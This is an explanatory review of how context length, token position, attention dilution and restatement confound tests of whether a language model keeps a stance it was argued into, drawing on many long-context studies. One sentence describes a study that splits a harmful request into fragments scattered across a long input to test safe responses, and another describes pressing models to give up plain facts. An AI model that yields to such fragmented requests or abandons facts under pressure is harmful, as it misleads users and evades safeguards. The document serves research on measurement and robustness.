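# Context length and token position as confounds in measuring how long a language model keeps an induced stance

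## What a stance-persistence test measures

A stance-persistence test measures whether a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keeps a position it has been argued into. The experimenter asks the model for its position on a disputed question, argues for the opposite position, and later in the same conversation checks which position the model states. Such tests matter more as conversations grow longer, because people now leave these systems running for hours on research or programming, and a position that a model picks up early could affect what it says and does long afterwards. The results are hard to interpret because a model's answers also depend on where a passage sits in the input and how much text surrounds it. Either factor can make a position seem to last or fade.

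### The basic test

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic estimates that a token in its Claude models is about 3.5 English characters. A conversation consists of turns, the messages that pass between user and model. The context window is all the text a model can draw on when it writes a reply, including the reply itself. Each new turn adds text to the window, which can hold one million tokens in recent Claude models, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*.

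A stance is the position a model states, or acts on, when someone asks it about a disputed question. The basic test has five steps. The experimenter asks a question that measures the stance (the probe), adds persuasive turns that argue for whichever position the model did not take, repeats the probe immediately, inserts unrelated exchanges as a delay, and then asks the probe a final time. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) ran this test with eight unrelated exchanges.

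Here, A denotes the model's first answer and B the position that the persuasive turns defend. The sequence A-B-B means that the induced stance persisted, A-B-A that it faded, and A-A-A that the arguments changed nothing. For example, suppose a model first favours research into climate geoengineering, then reads a case that the risks outweigh the benefits and answers B at the second probe. After eight unrelated exchanges, including a cookie recipe and a question about football, it answers B again or goes back to A at the third probe.

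The scheme has no name for a fourth possible sequence, A-A-B. A forced choice also cannot show when a model gives up A without taking up B. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed models to abandon plain facts such as 2 + 2 = 4, and counted a model as giving way if it either openly suspended judgement or endorsed the falsehood outright.

Chance can also produce every one of these sequences. If a model ignores the arguments and answers B at random 30 per cent of the time, then of its conversations that begin with A, 9 per cent will run A-B-B and 21 per cent A-B-A. A reader could mistake the first group for persuasion that lasted and the second for persuasion that wore off. A neutral arm controls for this by running the same conversation but replacing the persuasive turns with non-persuasive ones of equal length and form. The stance effect, E, is the rate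 of B in the persuaded arm minus the rate of B in the neutral arm.

Even with a neutral arm, the delay changes several things at once. Let a be the lead, the number of tokens before the persuasive turns; let s be the length of those turns, and d the distance, the number of tokens between their end and the probe. The context length L, which covers everything before the probe, is a + s + d. Suppose a is 500, s is 1,500, and the second probe directly follows the persuasive turns, so d is 0 and L is 2,000. Eight unrelated exchanges of 500 tokens each then raise d to 4,000 and L to 6,000, ignoring the few tokens of the second probe. The persuasive text, which filled the last three quarters of the input, now ends a third of the way through. If the model answers A this time, the basic test cannot show whether the cause is the distance, the total length, the new relative position or the content of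 the unrelated exchanges.

### What can persist when the weights stay fixed

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and a conversation does not change them. Anything that persists from one turn to a later turn must therefore come from the text still in the input.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how earlier text continues to affect a model's output. Attention moves information between positions in the input. For every token, each attention head computes a key, which indexes what the position holds, and a value, which carries the information itself. The model stores both in a cache. When it processes a later token, it computes a query and draws in each stored value in proportion to how well its key matches the query. An argument from the third turn affects an answer in the twentieth because the model retrieves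 information about it from the cache while writing that answer.

The cache can't hold information that the transcript lacks. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the same model then reaches the same internal states, apart from small rounding differences.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the programming interface keeps nothing between requests by default, so a developer using Claude sends the full conversation history each time. The developer can also write the earlier messages attributed to the model. An experimenter can therefore build a "persuaded" conversation that never took place, or delete the persuasive turns from a real one. After such a deletion, traces of the persuasion remain only in other messages, such as the model's statement of its new stance.

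Deletion can also be unplanned. Some services replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary (called compaction), and some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages. If the stance then disappears, the persuasive text may have been removed, and the result would reflect the software around the model.

### Two views of attitude change

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's stated belief as a distribution over answers y to a question x. A belief shift is the change from p(y | x, ∅), the distribution without accumulated context, to p(y | x, c), the distribution with accumulated context c. The paper defines a shift in behaviour the same way, with a choice of action in place of an answer. These definitions count every effect of context, even one that vanishes when the experimenter rewords the question. The operational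 view of attitude change is stricter. It requires the shift to persist when the experimenter changes the position, length, wording or filler (unrelated text that alters length or distance without arguing for either side).

The best argument for the operational view is that such a shift allows predictions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts about the same unknown fact, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from the answers to one group of prompts and used it to predict the answers to the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95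 per cent of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

In another experiment from the same work, one closer to induced stances, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then drew several probability estimates from each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case was associated with the stretch of reasoning that came before. The weights were the same throughout, so the difference lay in the text. Smolin and Wilder therefore distinguish the beliefs of a model from the beliefs of an instance, meaning a model together with the text in its context window. An induced stance would belong to the instance. Chalmers reaches a similar view through philosophical argument in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He takes the user's interlocutor to be a virtual entity bound to one conversation's memory, with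 "quasi-beliefs" that, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes, may or may not be genuine beliefs.

None of this required anyone to argue with the models, and each problem called for a single decision about a matter of fact. Smolin and Wilder also grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

The sceptic argues that if a model's fixed weights and the text in its input together determine how likely each answer is, the word "attitude" refers to nothing further. For example, if someone inserts into the history an argument that never happened, including a concession the model never wrote, the model will respond exactly as it would have if the exchange had been real. By contrast, a person who changes her mind in an argument differs from one who only reads a forged record of it.

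A model may also keep a stance because it is imitating human writing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* makes this kind of argument about signs of consciousness. Developers train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation, so human-like behaviour has an explanation in them that it lacks in animals. Similarly, people who concede a point in writing usually stand by it later, so a model that imitates such writing well would stay with B whether or not it held any view.

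One version of this scepticism comes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting interlocutor. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are far richer. They say that in Llama 3 70B, a model small by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 attention links to earlier positions, and that some of what these links carry resembles beliefs or plans. This is a good reply to the view that the model merely processes the transcript afresh at each step. But it does not refute the sceptic's main premise, because on their own account the same model rebuilds essentially the same states from the same transcript.

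In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan urges caution about using the word "belief" for a simple chatbot, because it cannot check its words against the world. He thinks less caution is needed as systems become able to see images, retrieve web pages or run code.

A test can address only part of this dispute. Strict sceptics deny that anything computed from text could be an attitude, and any sequence of answers is compatible with that view. Milder sceptics hold that the model merely echoes whatever nearby or prominent text favours B. If they are right, its answers should become inconsistent when an experimenter moves that text, changes the filler or rewords the question.

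### The rival explanations

Five effects can produce an apparently persistent or fading stance when no robust shift has taken place.

| Explanation | How it works in the test | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Recency bias: greater influence of text near the end of the input | The second probe comes right after the persuasive text | A firm stance that then fades |
| Mid-context neglect: weaker use of text in the middle of the input | Unrelated turns push the persuasive text away from the end | Decay |
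| Dilution: a passage's share of attention falls as other text comes in | Unrelated turns compete with the persuasive text | Decay |
| Primacy bias: greater influence of text near the start of the input | Persuasive turns near the start keep a favoured place | Persistence |
| Restatement | The model's own B answer stays in the input, and the model repeats it | Persistence |

Recency bias inflates the starting measurement. The second probe is given when the persuasive text's influence is strongest, so any fall from that level overstates what the model later lost. The model may only have been following the last thing it read.

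Mid-context neglect, which many researchers call "lost in the middle", and dilution both look like forgetting. Neglect depends on where the passage sits relative to the two ends of the input, while dilution depends on how much other text competes with it, regardless of position. The basic test adds competing text and shifts the passage's relative position at the same time. The size of each effect depends on the model and the task.

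Primacy bias and recency bias can affect the same conversation. The persuasive turns usually come soon after the first probe, which puts them near the start of the context. Primacy bias may therefore strengthen their influence on the last answer, even though recency bias inflated the second. These errors bias measured persistence in opposite directions, but they won't necessarily cancel.

The experimenter causes part of the restatement, because the second probe prompts the model to write B into the conversation. Some designs prompt more restatement. Jeong and colleagues asked their agents, before a later task, to say whether they agreed with the target stance, put it in their own words and name a consideration they would apply in future. A model's hidden reasoning may add more copies of B, because Anthropic's interface keeps earlier reasoning in the input by default for recent Claude models,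 though it removes it for some older ones. The first answer, A, also stays in the input and may pull the model back towards its original stance.

A forked probe keeps the restatements that probing creates out of the conversation. The experimenter copies the conversation, probes the copy and then discards it. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ContextEcho* to measure long programming sessions, so that earlier measurements could not affect later ones.

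### What a flat curve leaves open

Suppose an experimenter controls for all five effects, and E stays level and well above zero as the distance grows from 0 to 50,000 tokens. Position, length and restatement no longer explain the result, but good retrieval still does. A model that could find any passage in its input equally easily would answer the same way at every distance, because it would be using the same argument each time.

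Ding and colleagues had a related difficulty with a different trait. They found that many models drift from their usual assistant manner during long programming sessions. They define this drift by the responses alone, without assuming that any inner state has changed. Inserting one short exchange, which reminded the model of its identity and gave a sample answer, restored the manner in nearly all the models they measured, and they detected no decay over the stretches they tested. But placebo exchanges suggested that the insertion worked as a general reset of tone, so the effect may have had little to do with the reminder's particular message.

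Some evidence suggests that stance shifts don't depend only on retrieving particular passages. Geng and colleagues had models read long political texts, then masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. The shifts did not shrink consistently. Grok 4's shift rate after conservative texts stayed between 83 and 90 per cent with 10 to 200 sentences masked. A sceptic could reply that a book's general framing is also text in the input. Geng and colleagues also measured the shifts straight after the reading, so their results don't show how long the shifts last.

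A recall check, which tests whether the model can still report what the persuasive turns said, helps explain fading more than persistence. If the model reports the argument accurately but gives its original answer, A, it is unlikely to have lost the text, although it may find a passage on request and still make little use of it when answering the probe. If it reports the argument accurately and gives the induced answer, B, that answer could reflect either retrieval or a change in attitude. Telling these apart requires further evidence from new wordings of the question and from choices that depend on the stance. Both kinds of evidence are useful because a model's stated position and its behaviour can change at different rates. After debates staged by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and its behaviour in 40.6 per cent, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed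 its stated position in 24.9 per cent and its behaviour in 40.0 per cent.

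## How position in the context changes what a model uses

Researchers have mostly measured the effects of position with factual questions. They put the text containing the answer at a chosen place in a long input and check whether the model answers correctly. A stance has no correct answer, so these results apply to stances only by analogy. But persuasive text can affect a later answer only if the model uses it, and these experiments show which parts of an input a model tends to underuse.

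### The U-shaped curve

In the best-known experiment, *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors chosen for their relevance to the question. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage and kept the rest of the input the same.

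Given 20 passages, or about 2,900 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8 per cent of the questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 53.8 per cent when it came tenth and 63.2 per cent when it came last. Accuracy plotted against position forms a U. The higher accuracy at the start reflects primacy bias, the higher accuracy at the end reflects recency bias, and the dip in the middle reflects mid-context neglect.

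GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1 per cent with no passages, slightly better than when it was given passages with the answer in the middle. In a stance test, the model gives its first answer, A, without the persuasive text, so a model that used the text this little would go back to A.

The shape of the curve depended on the model. Claude-1.3 lost only about four points between its best and worst positions. The smallest version of Llama 2 showed only recency bias, while the two larger versions showed the full U-shaped curve.

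Liu and colleagues also put the question both before and after the material. In a simpler task, looking up a random identifier in a long list, this raised one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 45.6 per cent at its worst position to a perfect score. With the Wikipedia passages, it hardly changed how accuracy varied with position. The basic stance test also places probes before and after the persuasive turns. An argument is more like a passage than a list of identifiers, so asking the question early probably won't remove the effects of position.

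### What changes as the window fills

Some later experiments with much longer inputs found no dip in the middle. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, proposed that the dip depends on how full the context window is. This is the relative input length, L / W, where L is the length of the input and W is the size of the window.

They tested six open models with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each problem stated a few facts, for example that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. A reasoning question asked whether Samantha is younger than Julian, and a paired retrieval question asked about one of the stated facts. The 400 problems covered comparisons between people, the rooms they were in, if-then rules and the contents of boxes. They put the relevant text first, in the middle or last,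 and added irrelevant text until the input filled between 6 and 100 per cent of the window.

They summarised the results with three measures, where acc is the accuracy at a given position:

- Primacy intensity: PriMi = acc(first) − acc(middle)
- Recency intensity: ReCi = acc(last) − acc(middle)
- Middle-loss intensity: LiMi = PriMi + ReCi if both are above zero, and 0 otherwise

For GPT-3.5-Turbo with 20 passages, these formulas give a PriMi of 22.0 points, a ReCi of 9.4 and a LiMi of 31.4.

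When the input filled up to about half the context window, the middle was the weakest position for relevant text. LiMi peaked when the input filled about 25 per cent of the window for reasoning questions and about 38 per cent for retrieval questions. Beyond half, the advantage of the start fell steeply while the advantage of the end held, so accuracy came to depend on how far the relevant text was from the end. In a full window, for example, Llama-3-70B reasoned best when the relevant text came last, less well when it was in the middle and worst when it came first.

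LiMi can be misleading here because it is zero whenever accuracy at the start is no higher than in the middle. For example, accuracies of 55, 60 and 90 per cent at the start, middle and end give a LiMi of zero, even though the model still uses the middle poorly.

Veseli and colleagues found the same trends with 100 factual questions about Wikipedia pages. In *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models also generally favoured the most recent text, and in long inputs they often used the middle better than the start.

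In the paired questions, position affected reasoning mainly when retrieval failed. When a model answered the retrieval question correctly, it got the matching reasoning question right 72 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 35 to 52 per cent when it failed the retrieval question. The difference ranged from 24 points for Llama-3-70B to 44 for Qwen-2.5-32B. After successful retrieval the position curves flattened, and for some models, such as Mistral-Small-24B, they were nearly level, but after failed retrieval, reasoning accuracy dipped markedly in the middle of the context.

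Position therefore seems to affect mainly whether a model finds the text, and much less how it uses the text afterwards. The evidence is correlational and noisy, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time and some retrievals counted as successful were lucky guesses. If induced stances depend on retrieval in the same way, position should matter little in conversations where the model passes a recall check.

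### What happens to a persuasive opening

Filler shifts the persuasive turns towards the start of the input and also uses up the context window. The midpoint of those turns is (a + s/2) / L of the way through the input. The table extends the earlier example, which had a 500-token lead and 1,500 tokens of persuasive turns, to more distances and two window sizes.

| Distance d | Context length L | Midpoint of persuasive turns | Share of a 32,000-token window | Share of a 128,000-token window |
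|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 50% | 8% | 2% |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 21% | 19% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 12,000 | 10% | 38% | 9% |
| 28,000 | 30,000 | 4% | 94% | 23% |

The persuasive turns are near the probe at first, reach the middle of the context after only 500 tokens of filler, and then move closer to the start as more filler is added. A model with a U-shaped curve could therefore seem to lose the stance and later regain it without any change of attitude.

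How full the window is matters in the last two rows. If the pattern that Veseli and colleagues found holds, a model with the smaller window would still favour the persuasive opening at 12,000 tokens, when its window is less than half full, but not at 30,000, when it is nearly full. A model with the larger window would still favour the opening at 30,000 tokens, which fill less than a quarter of its window. Someone comparing the two models at that length could wrongly conclude that the second holds its stances more firmly. Comparing them at equal shares of their windows avoids this error but makes the distances from the opening unequal.

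How full the window is explains only part of the effect. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, one with a window of about 4,000 tokens and one with about 16,000. Their 20 passages filled roughly 72 per cent of the first window and 18 per cent of the second, so the half-window rule predicts a much weaker primacy bias in the first. Yet the two accuracy curves were nearly identical, at 75.8 and 75.7 per cent when the answer was in the first passage and 53.8 and 54.1 per cent when it was in the tenth. One possible reason is that a model's advertised limit may not match the lengths it learned to handle in training. Veseli and colleagues suspect that the dip in short inputs comes from training mostly on short texts. Window size is therefore only a rough guide to where the curve will change.

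### Where the biases arise

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, estimated how much each position contributes, at each layer, to predicting the next word. They slid a ten-word window along a text, which put every word in every position in turn, and then averaged over the words so that the particular words could not cause differences between positions.

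In the early layers, the last two of the ten positions accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the total, compared with 20 per cent if all positions mattered equally. Their share grew with depth until the final layer relied almost entirely on the word just before the prediction. Primacy bias was weaker. It peaked in the early layers, where the first two positions accounted for more than 25 per cent in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, and then declined.

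Scrambling the words barely changed these profiles (correlations above 0.99), so the preference for certain positions seems to come from the model rather than the text. However, nouns, verbs and other content words kept more influence from early positions than words such as "the" and "of" did.

These results explain recency bias better than they explain what happens to an argument made twenty turns ago. The last word naturally matters most when the task is to predict the next one. The four models were also old. The middle became weaker in a further check with 50-word windows, but even that check used far less text than a conversation.

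### How much of the effect remains in recent models

Large recent models show little of the original position effect on the same kind of task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-passage experiment with 500 questions in each of four languages in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with more than 20 for GPT-3.5. The small Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 6.8 points, and DeepSeek-V4's gap rose to 6.2 in Arabic.

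Most of the models still did slightly better with the answer near either end. But the gap between the best and worst of five positions can never be negative, so chance probably accounts for part of these small gaps. The new test was also easier in one respect, because its distractors were random passages rather than passages chosen for relevance to the question.

Twenty passages fill only a small part of a modern context window. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) inserted invented facts into Balzac's fiction at ten depths, with inputs that filled from 10 to 100 per cent of each model's window. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found nearly all the facts at every depth, but GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to about 80 per cent for facts halfway through the text. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a pronounced U-shaped curve, and its accuracy on questions that needed inference dropped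 to nearly 50 per cent in the middle. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (McKinnon, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, retrieving all 26 test facts even when the document nearly reached the input limit.

GPT-5-mini is also an exception to the half-window rule. With its window full, it recovered all ten facts when most of them were near the two ends, and none when they were clustered around the middle. Each result comes from a single quiz, but they show that the model could still use the start of a full window.

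The surrounding text can matter more than the length. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a maths problem either in the middle or at the end of inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. With neutral prose as filler, three of the five models tested were within four points as accurate in the middle as at the end, at every length. They also tested four newer models with other maths problems as filler. When those problems came with worked solutions, three of the four models stayed within four points at 64,000 tokens, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32. When they came without answers, all four lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle, depending on the length.

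Each condition had only 50 problems, so small differences mean little. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have confused one problem with another. In the five older models, 76 per cent of wrong answers at the middle position matched the solution to a filler problem, compared with 22 per cent at the end. This suggests that in a stance test, filler made up of other disputed questions could produce a position effect that neutral filler would not.

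Reasoning at length before answering does not always remove the effect of position. Three of the four newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested reasoned this way, and they still did worse in the middle of the context when the filler problems had no answers. Li and colleagues, by contrast, report that position barely affects such models.

Adding a second copy of the maths problem at the end largely removed the loss. At 8,000 tokens, it brought all nine models back to within four points of their end-position accuracy. A model's restatement of B might have the same effect and hide any failure to use the original argument.

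Subject matter also changes the pattern. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models favoured the end of the input when answering questions about program code. The start could be the weakest position, particularly for COBOL code.

There is little evidence on how position affects behaviour, which is closer to a stance than fact-finding is. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split a harmful request into fragments, put them in different regions of a long input and measured how often the model responded safely. Position made only a small difference for GPT-oss-120b at 16,000 tokens.

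The order of options within the probe can have a larger effect than the position of the text. Li and colleagues moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions from first to last place. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 8.1 points when it answered directly, and GPT-5.2's varied by 20.8 points in Chinese even when it reasoned step by step. A similar preference for options in certain positions could affect a probe that offers two stances. If both arms use the same order, much of this preference cancels out of the stance effect, E.

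Developers seldom publish figures showing how sensitive a model is to position. Zhang and colleagues searched the release materials for their four newer models for results from seven families of long-context tests, including the standard ones that vary position, and found none in the main results tables. An experimenter who needs a model's position curve will usually have to measure it, using the same context lengths and kind of filler as the stance test.

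## How added length weakens the effect of earlier text

Added text can reduce a passage's share of attention. Unrelated text can do this if it contains enough tokens, but a small amount of text on the same question can also do it because it matches the attention query. Researchers disagree about how much harm unrelated text does on its own.

### The attention formula

Each attention head scores every position by how well its key matches the current token's query. A function called softmax turns these scores, written z, into shares that add up to 1. The share w that a passage receives is:

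w = (sum of e^z over the passage's tokens) / (sum of e^z over all tokens in the input)

Suppose that the s tokens of the persuasive turns all have the same score. The input also holds u unrelated tokens, which score lower by Δu, and r rival tokens, which answer the same question differently and score lower by Δr. The formula then simplifies to:

w = s / (s + u × e^(−Δu) + r × e^(−Δr))

The table uses s = 1,500, as in the earlier example, and leaves out the lead. It sets Δu to 5 and Δr to 0, so the rival text matches the probe as well as the persuasive text does.

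| Text added after the persuasive turns | Share of attention left to them |
|---|---|
| 4,000 unrelated tokens | 98% |
| 28,000 unrelated tokens | 89% |
| 3,500 unrelated tokens and 500 rival tokens | 74% |
| 2,500 unrelated tokens and 1,500 rival tokens | 50% |

Each rival token draws as much attention as e^5, or about 148, unrelated ones, so 500 rival tokens take more attention away from the persuasive text than 28,000 tokens of unrelated chat. If the unrelated tokens scored as high as the persuasive ones, their number would matter far more. Adding 4,000 of them would cut the persuasive text's share of attention to 27 per cent, and adding 28,000 would cut it to 5 per cent.

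The gaps in real models can be as large as the one in the example. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured them in Llama-3.1-8B, using the small set of attention heads that find relevant text. The passage containing the answer scored about 7 to 10 higher than a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 higher than passages on the same topic. On average, one token from a same-topic passage had the same weight as 340 tokens of the repeated sentence.

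Accuracy followed a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues kept the input at 128,000 tokens and replaced increasing shares of the filler with same-topic passages that lacked the answer. Much of the drop in accuracy came with the first replacements. In one setting, 58 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss had occurred by the time these passages made up a tenth of the filler.

The formula describes a single attention head, and a model has many heads with different scores. A large share of attention also does not guarantee a large effect. For example, many heads put much of their attention on the first token of the input, which carries little information.

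### How a prompt's trace fades

If all tokens had equal attention scores, a prompt of s tokens followed by d more tokens would receive s / (s + d) of the attention. As d grows, this share falls. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) compared this rate of decline with what happens inside small models. Xiang took pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, in phrasing, in language or in subject, and added the same human-written text after both, so any remaining difference in the model's internal states had to come from the prompts.

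The difference shrank roughly as a power of the distance. In trained models, beyond the first layers, 20 to 28 per cent of the difference remained after a tenfold increase in distance. With attention spread equally over all tokens, about 10 per cent would have remained after the same increase at long distances. In a model early in its training, raising the prompt's attention scores to cancel the dilution stopped the decay, which is evidence that dilution caused the decay in that model.

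A stance test has the same structure as Xiang's experiment when its persuaded and neutral arms contain identical filler, so Xiang's result suggests that the two arms grow more alike internally as the model reads that filler. But Xiang's shared text was encyclopaedia passages, which the model could process with little attention to the prompt. A probe on the disputed question is directly related to the persuasive turns, which may then receive high attention scores again. Xiang also tested only models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, over no more than about 2,000 tokens.

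### Losses despite good retrieval

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that can find everything it needs in a long input can also use it properly. They split short problems into evidence followed by a question, and inserted filler between the two. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, programming and the addition of three variables from a list of 50. In a separate run, the models had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any deviation counted as a failure.

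With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97 per cent of the multiple-choice problems exactly, the same share as with no filler, but its accuracy on them fell from 63.2 to 39.0 per cent. Overall, Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9 to 85 percentage points. The largest loss was in the addition task, where Llama's accuracy fell from 96 to 11 per cent. Its recitation score on that task also fell by 17 points, so retrieval was imperfect there.

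Three further experiments tried to remove the distraction and leave only the length:

- **Blank filler.** Du and colleagues replaced the essays with whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, Llama lost 48 points on the addition task and 7 on school mathematics, while Mistral-7B lost 30 on school mathematics.
- **Evidence beside the question.** They moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, so that the lead grew while the distance stayed at zero. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.
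- **Masked filler.** They blocked all attention to the filler but kept its place in the numbering of positions. Both models lost at least 7.9 points on every task at 30,000 tokens.

The second experiment is especially relevant to stance tests because it shows a loss that distance from the question cannot explain. Lengthening the lead alone might weaken a stance in the same way.

Scores for larger commercial models of the time mostly fell less when whitespace was added. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school mathematics. A Claude model, however, fell 67.6 points to 14.6 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the whitespace disrupted the format of its answers as well as any reasoning behind them. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

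### Neutral text and rival statements

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) disputes that length itself weakens the effect of earlier text, at least in retrieval. Each input contained one statement of the form "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth, and ended by asking for the code. Liu held the length and the statement's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. This filler was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing (statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code).

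The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first two rows are for inputs of 32,000 tokens. In the last row, the accuracy range covers inputs from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the probability is for 32,000 tokens.

| Filler | Accuracy | Typical probability of the right code, relative to an input with no filler |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.96 to 0.99 | over 99% |
| Neutral, masked | 0.48 to 0.54 | about 30% |
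| Competing statements | 0.11 to 0.21 | about 1% |

Visible neutral text therefore barely reduced accuracy, while masking the same text reduced it by 46 percentage points with random numbers as filler. Three of the other four models were also nearly unaffected by up to 4,000 tokens of neutral text. The exception, OLMo-2-1B, dropped to an accuracy of 0.91 at about 2,000 tokens.

Direct contradictions accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy across the five models was 0.97 to 1.00 when no statement gave the river another code, and 0.25 to 0.52 when at least one did. Statements that shared only the form, such as one giving the code of a mountain, had very little effect. Zhang and colleagues found otherwise when they used unanswered maths problems as filler, so resemblance in form may matter more in reasoning tasks than in looking up a fact.

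The test exaggerates the effect of competition because nothing in the input marked one code as correct. The 32,000-token inputs contained about 50 contradictory codes on average, so even a model that found every statement would have had to guess. Some of the lost accuracy therefore reflects an ambiguous question rather than a failure of attention.

Liu also measured w, the share of attention that the statement received from the eight heads that attended to it most in a short input. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1 / w explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the input's length explained only 2 to 8 per cent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until w fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. If stances behave similarly, a model could appear to drop a stance suddenly even though its attention to the text that induced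 the stance declined gradually.

These figures show that attention predicts failure, but Liu did not test whether changing the attention changes the failures. The prediction also depends heavily on the contradictions. In inputs without them, attention explained only 2 to 10 per cent of the variance, partly because there was little loss to explain. The retrieval results come from one artificial task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

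### How far the two accounts conflict

Liu's strongest objection is that masking a passage leaves a long gap in the numbering of positions, and such gaps don't occur in training. The gap may cause the loss, which would make masked filler a poor control for length. Liu reproduced the masking effect on multiple-choice questions, with losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, but had no visible filler of that length for comparison.

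A smaller experiment compared visible filler text with the whitespace and masking that Du and colleagues used to minimise distraction. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 per cent on multiple-choice questions with no filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5 per cent on the same questions when the filler was neutral visible text, 53.9 per cent when it was masked and 36.0 per cent when it was whitespace. Whitespace and masking therefore lowered the score more than visible text did.

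Their results with essays are harder to dismiss, because adding 7,500 tokens of visible, unrelated prose lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on multiple-choice questions by 21 points. Liu acknowledges that length may still hurt reasoning. The simplest way to reconcile the two papers is to suppose that models can easily copy a code from a long input but have more trouble working something out from distant evidence. Neither paper tested this directly by giving the same models both tasks with the same long, visible filler.

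Other experiments confirm that competition between passages has an effect separate from length. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) kept the number of passages the same and their total length nearly constant, but replaced the strongest competing passages with weaker ones from the same collection. The models then recovered more of the answers.

Length still matters when passages compete. Gao and colleagues gradually shortened inputs from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens by removing either same-topic passages or random ones. Down to 47,000 tokens, both methods raised accuracy by nearly the same amount, even though removing random passages left all the same-topic ones in place. Removing same-topic passages had a clear advantage only when almost none remained. Added length may therefore do little harm in an input without competing passages and considerably more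 in one that already contains them.

### From retrieval to stances

Applying these results to stances is an inference, as it was with the position experiments. If the inference holds, later text on the disputed question competes with the persuasive turns, while unrelated chat mostly adds length. In the geoengineering example, a short exchange about the benefits of cooling the planet could weaken an induced B more than many thousands of tokens about recipes and football.

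Unlike a random code, text on the same question also gives the model reasons. If the model returns to A after reading a case for A, the new case may have drawn attention away from the old one, or it may have been more persuasive when the model compared the two. Filling the delay with such text therefore tests resistance to a second round of persuasion, and a fall in E would not show that the first stance had faded by itself.

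An argument could also withstand added length better than a single hidden fact. A persuasive passage of 1,500 tokens usually makes several points, and the model may need to retrieve only one of them to answer B. The passage's length also gives it more weight in the attention formula, and any restatement of B would help. Xiang argues that much of a prompt's remaining effect late in a conversation probably travels through the text that the prompt led the model to write. The induced stance could then persist after most of the attention to the original argument is gone.

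However, answering a probe may require the model to apply an argument to a differently worded question as well as retrieve it, which is closer to the reasoning tasks that Du and colleagues used. If length interferes with applying the argument, the model will use it less in the persuaded arm, and E will shrink even if the model passes a recall check.

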